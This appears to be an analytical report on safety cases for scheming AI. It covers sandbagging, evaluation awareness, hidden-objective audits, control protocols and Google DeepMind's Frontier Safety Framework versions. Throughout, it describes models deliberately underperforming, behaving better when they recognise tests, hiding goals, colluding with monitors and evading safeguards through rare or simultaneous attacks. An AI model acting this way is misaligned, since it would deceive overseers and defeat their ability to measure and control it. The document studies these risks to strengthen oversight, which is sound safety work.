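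The red team's most effective method was to train its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked natural. Cruder sandbagging can leave traces. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that a small model, Llama-3-8B, put 58 percent of its answers on two of the available letters when researchers told it to underperform. An evaluator could look for that pattern but shouldn't expect it from a more capable model with a reason to avoid it.

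*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a comparison that developers could borrow. A model answers harmless questions under two conditions. In one, it sees only the question. In the other, a note presents the question as part of a made-up "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery" and warns that models scoring above a ceiling will have the capability removed. If the model does worse with the note, the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the drop. The method would miss a model that sandbags in both conditions or recognizes that the note is fake.

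Evaluators rely heavily on reading what the model wrote. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the measurements might be misleading. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model graded 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card.

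Such reviews probably catch a model that writes out why it should fail. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that they miss reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that when the grading model comes from the same family as the tested model, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Experiments on recognising tests

To fail on purpose only in tests, a model must be able to tell a test from real use. Current models are fairly good at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The score, AUROC, is roughly how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the closed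 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model from each company did better than its older ones.

This measures what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming the model answers honestly, which they did not test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained probes on the internal activity of six models and found that all six represented tests and real use differently, with a probe AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

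A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

The newest models give more cause for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The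 drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a couple of days' work on a single, very obvious trap.

Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found evidence that the model took the situation for a test and let that affect a concrete choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

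Test scores alone cannot show whether a model is still below the trigger. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that ordinary evaluation scores do not determine how far a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

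A model's ability to recognize tests damages tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A developer who measures how often a model takes shortcuts when unobserved will underestimate the rate if the model behaves better in tests. Halden is testing whether its model could get a flaw past a monitor, and it tells the model to try. Its score will be accurate even if the model recognizes the test, as long as the model follows the instruction. Recognition becomes a problem for Halden only if the model also has some reason to underperform.

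### Can training bring out what a model hides?

Developers have a good reply to the worry about sandbagging. They can train the model on the task until it does its best, as the usual inability argument already requires. The sandbagging game supports this reply, because all of the sandbaggers recovered their full performance when the blue team trained them on a single correct demonstration of the test task.

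The training also raised the scores of some honest models, which is partly why the blue team still accused the wrong ones. This matters much less for a trigger, because Halden only needs to know how well its model can do, not whether it was sandbagging. If training lifts an honest model from 10 successes to 25, Halden has learned that the model can manage 25.

With the invented numbers from before, a model that failed the test still had a 19 percent chance of being capable. If training made nine out of ten sandbaggers try their best, that chance would fall to 6 percent. If training worked on only half of them, it would fall to 12 percent.

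It is uncertain which of these is closer to the truth. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to bring back to full performance than models that sandbag because of goals of their own. Their tests also had clear correct answers. Training removed the sandbagging only when the demonstration came from the test in question. Demonstrations of other tasks did not remove it, nor did training the models not to refuse requests.

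That last result matters because developers often test a version of the model with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports using such a "helpful-only" variant to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Using this variant addresses open refusals, but it may do little about a model that appears to help while covertly underperforming.

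Another difficulty with scheming is finding a source for the demonstration. The blue team got its demonstration from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones the team was investigating. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to get one from. Human red-teamers could demonstrate how to get a flaw past a monitor, and probably should, but they may not know the methods a very capable model would use.

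Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted in the test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model.

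*Claude Mythos*, a review of an Anthropic system card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a broader argument for trusting the test results. Developers run so many different tests, and have so many earlier models to compare against, that a model would find it very hard to keep a major weakness in its scores from being noticed unless it were much smarter. For example, a model that was very good at programming but oddly bad at sabotaging programs would stand out. But Mowshowitz also thinks some fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all the evaluations if it arrived at them during training without anyone noticing.

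Training on the task itself is the best of these defences, and a developer that does it thoroughly can still make a reasonable argument that a model well below the trigger lacks the capability. A developer that only prompts the model and reads the transcripts is relying on methods that failed in the only careful adversarial game used to test them. As models approach the trigger, even good training leaves some doubt, which more training of the same kind will not remove.

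### How much a model can improve between tests

A developer also needs a safety margin for what happens after the test. In METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months. Suppose that capability grows slightly faster than that and doubles every 3.6 months. If six months pass between assessments, it multiplies by:

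2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

So a developer that assesses its models every six months must act before they reach a third of the capability it fears. The margin must be larger than a factor of 3.2 because progress comes in jumps. By Cotra's figures, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is a 2.4-fold rise, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict a 1.6-fold rise. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, as its confidence interval shows, but a developer cannot assume that the error will be in its favour.

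METR's doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the six-month rise between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer that set its trigger at a particular task length would need a margin of about sevenfold to allow for both the six-month rise and this error.

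All of this concerns the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete. Task length is only a proxy for the ability to scheme, and nobody has shown that the two grow together. Even on METR's own tasks, a threefold rise in length does not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises.

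The proxy could overstate the danger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly. METR's new tasks included some that call for judgement, and the models lagged on those too. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

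Scheming for months inside a company would take a lot of judgement, so that ability may well grow more slowly than 3.2-fold in six months. But slipping one flaw past a monitor is a short programming task with a checkable result, the kind of work at which models have improved fastest. Until someone directly measures how fast that skill is growing, it is reasonable to plan with a rate close to METR's.

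Halden considers a score of 60 dangerous and acts at 20, which leaves a threefold margin. If scores rose in proportion to task length, that margin would be slightly too small for tests every six months. Halden tests every three months, in which time scores would rise about 1.8-fold, and it also tests each new model before giving it any access. Between tests, the software around the model can still change, and the model can receive further training. Halden could address much of this risk by treating a major change of either kind as a new model and testing it before giving it access.

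## The evidence that would have to replace inability

Suppose Halden's next model slips 25 flaws past Monitor A. The company can no longer cite inability, and it must keep the model away from its code until it publishes a safety case that rests on something else. The first systematic accounts of the other arguments a safety case can use came from Clymer and colleagues, who wrote about catastrophic risks from AI in general, and Balesni and colleagues, who applied the approach to scheming later in 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases, the UK's AI Security Institute has since built its own templates from Clymer and colleagues' arguments.

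A developer can argue that its model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is not inclined to try.

### What is left of inability

The claim that a model cannot scheme depends on three premises. The tests must measure the reasoning that scheming requires, they must bring out the best the model can do, and a model without this reasoning must be unable to cause the same harm another way. The last premise is easy to overlook. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, and these models don't need to come up with the plan themselves. Developers therefore also need evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that they would catch the resulting behaviour if someone had.

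A developer may lose the inability argument in stages. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scheming reasoning: visible reasoning, which a monitor can easily spot in what the model writes; obfuscated reasoning, which the model writes in a form a monitor could miss; and hidden reasoning, which the model does without writing anything the monitor can see. If a model can scheme only through visible reasoning, a developer that reads everything it writes has a good chance of catching it, so evidence that the model cannot obfuscate or hide its scheming reasoning is still useful after the trigger has fired.

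To argue that a scheming model could do no serious harm, the developer needs a complete list of harmful things it might do and tests showing that it fails at them even without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues add three abilities that tests for misuse usually leave out: sabotaging AI systems, sabotaging AI research, and persuading a few powerful people to take extreme actions. Whether the argument holds also depends on the model's job, since even a superhumanly persuasive model can't persuade anyone if it only sorts documents and can't write free text. Halden can't use this argument because its model will be editing training code and has just shown that it can sabotage such code.

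### Safeguards that would stop the model

A control argument is that the safeguards would stop the model even if it tried its best to cause harm. The evidence comes from a contest in which a blue team designs the safeguards and a red team makes the model attack them. A judge decides whether each attack is fair and whether a successful one is serious enough to matter. The contest ends when the red team has no more attacks that the judge will accept, though it can resume after deployment.

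Balesni and colleagues consider a hypothetical company that wants an AI agent to prepare training data for other models. The agent does well on most tests of visible scheming reasoning, and people will not always see its reasoning, so the company cannot claim that the agent is unable to scheme. The agent also succeeds about half the time when told to poison a dataset in a simulation without safeguards, so the company cannot claim that it is harmless either.

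The blue team first has a weaker model check the agent's work, but this monitor misses subtle attacks. It then tries a monitor built on the same model as the agent, and the red team shows that the two could collude. Finally it adds probes that read the agent's internal activity. The combined monitoring now misses 1 percent of attacks, human reviewers miss 0.5 percent of those it flags, and half of the attacks that get through fail because the agent makes a mistake:

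(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) × 0.5 ≈ 0.75 percent

The judge accepts this risk. Balesni and colleagues invented all of these numbers, and nobody had validated probes for this use when they wrote.

The company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attack, and it catches more than 98 percent of them, so an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly lose its access before it succeeds. Much of this protection disappears if many copies attack at once. If 100 copies each make one independent attempt before anyone can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

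1 − (1 − 0.0075)^100 ≈ 53 percent

Halden's promise to catch 99 percent of attempts should therefore also say how quickly the company can stop every copy.

The weakest premise is that the red team is better at beating the safeguards than the model would be. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to demonstrate this, and doubted that it would stay true of very capable models. For now, the red team has some advantages. It can learn from failed attacks that would have exposed a real schemer, and it may know security procedures that the model does not. But red team members who own shares in the company have a reason not to find a flaw that would delay a launch. Human reviewers also grow less alert after months without an incident, and anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without safeguards.

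### Evidence that the model would not try

Clymer and colleagues call the remaining kind of argument trustworthiness. The developer has to show that the model behaved well in many reliable tests and that it will keep doing so once deployed. It might behave differently because users press it in ways that testers did not, or because a very rare input triggers something the tests missed.

Tests are less reliable when the model may be a schemer. Developers can build honeypots, situations in which a misaligned model would see a tempting chance to gain power or weaken oversight. A schemer might pass because it recognises the trap, or because it thinks the opportunity is real but too risky. It might also act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. Such a model would have about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 honeypots, but would then misbehave about 100 times in a million real opportunities.

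In Balesni and colleagues' example, the agent behaves well in 999 of 1,000 honeypots, and the company cites this as supporting evidence in its safety case. A real company should probably worry quite a lot about the one honeypot in which the agent did not behave well.

A developer could instead argue from how it trained the model. Researchers would identify which features of training produce signs of scheming, and the developer would show that its own training had none of them. For example, training that makes a model care only about the very near future might make scheming less likely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that this sort of evidence is hard to collect because the method helps most in cases where an overseer would not have noticed a problem. The only concrete safety cases for misalignment it discusses are inability and control.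 Balesni and colleagues likewise gave evidence about a model's disposition only a supporting role.

Clymer and colleagues expected that developers would eventually also rely on deference, an argument in which credible AI advisers vouch for other AI systems. Deference doesn't help a developer that cannot yet show that any capable model is trustworthy, because the developer would first have to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

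### Anthropic's sketches

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to write its ASL-4 measures before any of its models reached ASL-3. In November 2024, when its models were still at ASL-2 and it did not yet need the evidence, Roger Grosse sketched three possible components of an ASL-4 safety case on Anthropic's alignment blog. A discussion post, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, quotes him as saying it was "not yet obvious" how to rule out certain threats once AIs had sophisticated strategic abilities. Grosse also wrote that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and that they were not Anthropic's official plan.

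One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers would look for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts) and pick out those of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The sketch includes a small and fairly strict if-then commitment, under which Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one if these features became active more than a handful of times in deployment.

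The features are hard to find. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that they must almost never be active when the model behaves well, yet automatic methods for interpreting a feature need examples of it being active. The sketch also requires that the model be unable to commit sabotage without activating them. If researchers switched off a feature in a test model and the sabotage stopped, that would show only that the feature mattered in that model, and another model might commit sabotage without activating it.

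The control sketch calls for simulated situations that the model cannot tell from real ones. A commenter on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* objects that the simulations don't need to look real, because the red team makes the model attack anyway. They only need to offer at least as good an opportunity to attack as real use does. Another commenter replies that a model that knows it is being tested might attack badly on purpose, making the safeguards look better than they are. The first commenter seems right if the red team can reliably get the model's best effort, but the experiments on sandbagging give some reason to doubt that it can.

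Realistic simulations may not be feasible in any case. One commenter imagines a user who asks the model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on number theory. Faking thousands of varied documents like that would be very expensive, so a model that received one could reasonably conclude that the user was real.

In the last sketch, incentives analysis, researchers examine whether training gave the model any reason to commit sabotage. This has much the same problem as Balesni and colleagues' argument from training, because the researchers would need to know which incentives lead to scheming.

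### Teams searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an objective that a model was hiding. In ordinary training, a second model, called the reward model, scores the first model's answers, and the first model can learn to exploit biases in the scoring. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

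Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed.

This result is good news for a company that audits its own model, but much less so for an outside evaluator who can only talk to it. Even the company should be careful about the result, because documents in the training data described the biases the model was hiding. If a model developed a goal by itself during training, there would probably be no such documents to find.

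A later replica of the model was harder to expose by questioning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built it from a publicly available model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The original researchers had drawn out information about the biases by having their model write the user's side of a conversation, which worked in 1.2 percent of samples, or describe an assistant in the third person, which worked in 11.4 percent. Neither method worked on the finished replica. The replication did find an internal feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but no teams of auditors tested it, so it is unknown whether the feature would have led them to the objective.

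For AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess when asked. For example, one model gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. An AI investigator could submit up to ten guesses about each model. When it used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right about 37 percent of the time. The best tools, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this above 50 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. Some tools found good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread, so a tool that works well when tested alone may add little to an actual audit.

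A model that does not hide is easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher with two hours to judge the models got all five right. The automated auditor's overall reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost clear evidence from individual transcripts when summarising thousands of them.

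The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to avoid detection, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. The audit is decent evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged it openly. But a scheming model, by definition, would hide its sabotage, and AuditBench suggests that an automated audit would miss many hidden behaviours.

### Training a model not to scheme

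OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to change models' disposition to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They never told the models to act covertly, but put them in situations where doing so would help the models reach a goal.

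They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The main principle bans covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert a human if it cannot comply. The training covered a narrow range of situations, but the tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

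The same training made the models more likely to recognise that they were in a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o3 mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of samples before the training and 4.5 percent afterwards, while o4-mini's rate rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. o3 took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning and fewer when they inserted them. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested.

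The written remarks about being tested cannot explain most of o3's improvement. Even if every remark after training prevented a covert action, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. For o4-mini, it could account for as many as 5.5 of the 8.4 points. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and no one knows how often that happened. The benefit was proportionally smaller on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the results directly, but we would expect a smaller benefit outside the scheming tests if recognising those tests explained some of the drop in covert actions.

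The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor before giving it the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, although red-teamers still found cases in which the model acted on it. A real schemer might try to resist the training, but this version did not. In a separate test, ordinary training after the anti-scheming training raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, still far below the original rate. Apollo Research concluded that the method was "not sufficient for future models".

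Apollo's later work gives more reason for caution. In July 2026, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their production models makes those models more inclined to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. In October, it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. A misaligned model that reasoned like this might pretend to accept anti-scheming training to keep its goals, a case the 2025 experiment left out.

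### Looking inside the model

A reliable way to read a model's internal activity would help with the problem in that study, since it might show that a model had recognised a test even if the model never wrote that it had. Such a method is also becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings make it harder for a developer to argue that its model can scheme only where a monitor would see it.

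Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks. That has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team announced that it now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

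Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one such method in May, and the company now monitors its production systems with tools of this kind. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

Such a monitor can still strengthen a control argument, because the developer can measure how many attacks it catches that the other safeguards miss. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the tool would have to detect hidden goals so reliably that finding none would mean the model had none.

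### Can a developer specify the evidence in advance?

The history of interpretability is a good reason not to name a specific method in a commitment. Anthropic wrote in its first policy, in 2023, that its ASL-4 measures might require techniques that did not exist yet, such as using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. If the company had promised that exact proof, it would now have to stop at that level or rewrite the promise.

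Even the broad categories may not fit a real model. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, which describes Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, Bowman (2025) judges that the traditional plan of basing safety on capability, alignment and control does not work well for today's models. In that report, Anthropic was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, but did not consider these points sufficient on their own.

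The same 2023 policy also called for an "affirmative case" that Anthropic's models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Nothing learned since has made this the wrong requirement, and a standard of proof can stay useful after the methods for meeting it are outdated. But the policy doesn't say how strong the case must be, so Anthropic decides for itself when the case is strong enough.

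A developer could add a numerical limit on risk. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one deployment window. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that the total existential risk over a company's lifetime might have to be below 0.25 percent. These limits are clear, but nobody can currently calculate whether a model meets them, so a company that published such a figure could end up defending a guess.

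A more useful commitment would specify a test that any auditing method must pass. Halden could promise not to rely on any audit for hidden goals until an outside red team has planted such goals in some models, mixed those models with honest ones, and had the auditors sort them. The auditors could question the models, read their internal activity, or use a technique that doesn't exist yet. Halden would only have to state in advance how many schemers the auditors must catch and how many honest models they may wrongly flag.

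The sample would need to be fairly large. If the auditors caught ten schemers out of ten, Halden could be 95 percent confident only that they catch at least 74 percent of such models, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. To show a rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence, they would have to catch 59 out of 59. That is a lot of models, but AuditBench already contains 56 with hidden behaviours. The larger doubt, which a bigger sample would not settle, is whether a goal that a red team puts into a model is as hard to find as one that arises by itself.

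So a developer can commit to the test and publish its preferred method as a draft. Grosse's sketches show why a draft is useful. Readers found problems with the simulations and the high-concern features while no deployment depended on either, and Anthropic could take the criticism into account without breaking a promise.

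## A direct trigger: stealth and situational awareness at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also published a draft of its thinking about scheming, but put it inside its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The company has issued four versions of the framework, and each one since the second, in February 2025, has included a trigger based on stealth and situational awareness. The company has hardly changed the trigger's wording, but it has repeatedly changed what it promises to do when a model meets the trigger.

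### Version 1.0: autonomy without deception

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the framework's first version a few days before the Seoul summit. It was built around critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk unless the company adds protections. The seven levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and none concerned deception.

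The closest was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind classed even this as a misuse risk, in which a person uses such a model to do harm. Misaligned AI appeared only in a list of future work, with a note that protecting against systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require new tests and controls.

For the dangers it did cover, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to give at least that much warning before a model reached a critical level.

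It also said that if the warning came before the protections were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. The company could avoid pausing only if the other steps achieved the same result. No model was to reach a critical level without appropriate security, and the company would not deploy one at that level without appropriate safeguards.

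The early reception was mixed. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* welcomed the progress on scientific methods but found little technical detail about how the company would run its tests. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

### Version 2.0: two levels and two safety cases

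In February 2025 Google DeepMind added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, by which it meant the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It did not say how likely this was. It set two critical levels for instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to achieve a goal.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further protections, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company's answer was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) in high-stakes deployments.

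At Level 2, the company can no longer detect or rule out the danger, even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its reasoning. The table of protections listed only "future work" for this level.

In the document, the model's level determines which safety case a developer can make. Below Level 1, the developer can argue that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control. Above Level 1, the developer must argue that its monitoring would catch the model's malicious behaviour and support this with a control evaluation, in which a red team makes the model attack the safeguards. The model counts as having reached Level 2 once the monitoring can no longer pass that evaluation.

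This comes close to the commitment Halden's example was meant to illustrate. It states when inability stops counting as a safety argument, what kind of evidence replaces it, and when that evidence is no longer enough either. Readers who disagree with the levels can still understand how they are supposed to work.

It was much weaker as a promise. The passage on safety cases described what "AI developers should" do, and the company wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company set no passing score for the control evaluation. If available protections were insufficient, its response plan "may involve" a pause, where version 1.0 had said "would". The company also replaced the sixfold compute figure with an intention to test the most powerful models regularly.

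At the same time, the company deleted the autonomy level, one of the framework's ordinary levels. It explained in a footnote that the new misalignment section, which was exploratory, now covered most of that level's advanced risk.

### The tests behind the trigger

The framework did not say how to measure stealth or situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues (2025) built tests for both in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. Five evaluations test stealth, or whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven test situational awareness, or whether it can work out facts about its deployment and apply them.

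The researchers used the results in a safety case for scheming inability. They argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of a top human, which they set at the 95th percentile of human ability. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and several OpenAI models, and found that none had reached the required level of either ability.

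According to Phuong and colleagues, a model that fails the tests very likely cannot scheme successfully. This holds only if the tests measure abilities that scheming requires.

Requiring both abilities gives the argument a second line of defence, because the model is safe if it lacks either one. How much this helps depends on whether the two sets of tests could go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has enough situational awareness despite failing those tests, and a 10 percent chance that it has enough stealth despite failing the others. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model has both is:

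0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

If both errors have the same cause, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. Sandbagging would be such a cause, since a model that deliberately failed one set of tests would probably fail the other too. Poor elicitation (failing to draw out the model's best performance) would be another if the testers used the same methods for both sets.

A model could also meet the framework's trigger as written while falling short of the standard in the safety case, because the trigger requires only getting around *basic* oversight, which a person well below the 95th percentile might manage. This mismatch became harder to defend in 2026, when the company reclassified the trigger as a warning of lesser harm. When the paper appeared, the framework was concerned only with severe harm.

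### Version 3.0: the levels become illustrations

In September 2025 Google DeepMind kept both instrumental-reasoning levels and labeled each "illustrative". It wrote that it expected its approach to change substantially because the field was so young, and that the section was "therefore illustrative only". It gave no criteria for deciding whether the risk from a model at these levels was acceptable, and it left misalignment off its list of risk domains.

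In February, the company had believed that monitoring the chain of thought was "an effective mitigation", but it now called this "one possible mitigation". It also removed the explanation of the two safety cases and the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) nevertheless described the update, reasonably, as an expansion of the company's approach to misalignment. The company had extended its critical levels for AI research to cover misalignment as well as misuse. When a model reached one of those levels, the company would review a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release. This is a real improvement, because a scheming model might do most of its damage inside the company.

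However, the gain depended on using AI research ability as a proxy. A model reaches the lower of the two research levels if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Version 2.0 gave a twofold speed-up as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 dropped the figure. The direct trigger, which a model could have reached while still a mediocre researcher, no longer required any action.

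Version 3.0 was also the first to state the inability argument as a general rule. If a model had reached no critical level, the company would consider its severe risk acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

### Version 3.1: one tracked level

Google DeepMind partly restored the direct trigger's force in April 2026, when it introduced tracked capability levels. These sit below the critical levels and mark a risk of "significant but not severe" harm. One covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition repeats that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word. In an April addition to their post, Flynn and colleagues said the new levels would help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

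Level 2 has gone. The framework no longer contains a level for models that can undermine human control despite monitoring.

| Version | Trigger for scheming | Response | If protections are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | None specific to scheming | The company "would" pause or take other steps |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Two exploratory levels | Monitor written reasoning at Level 1; research for Level 2 | The company "may" pause |
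| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same two levels, as illustrations | Monitoring as a possibility at Level 1; research for Level 2 | No clause for these levels |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | One tracked level | Periodic risk assessments, with safeguards if needed | No release or high-risk internal use until the company accepts the risk |

Under version 3.1, the company must fully assess a new frontier model's capabilities before first releasing it outside Google, except for some low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. If it finds that the model has reached no tracked or critical level, it deems the risk acceptable for both deployment and further development. The company has thus extended the inability rule to its new, lower levels. It does not have to make any other argument about scheming for a model that stays below them, so its judgment that the risk is acceptable depends heavily on tests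 that a sandbagging model could fail on purpose.

If the model has reached the tracked level, the company assesses the risk that remains after its protections, then and periodically afterwards. The assessment may consider the model's propensities, its capabilities and the company's defences. It must cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. If the internal risk is unacceptable without more safeguards, the company will add them, for example by monitoring the model's chain of thought.

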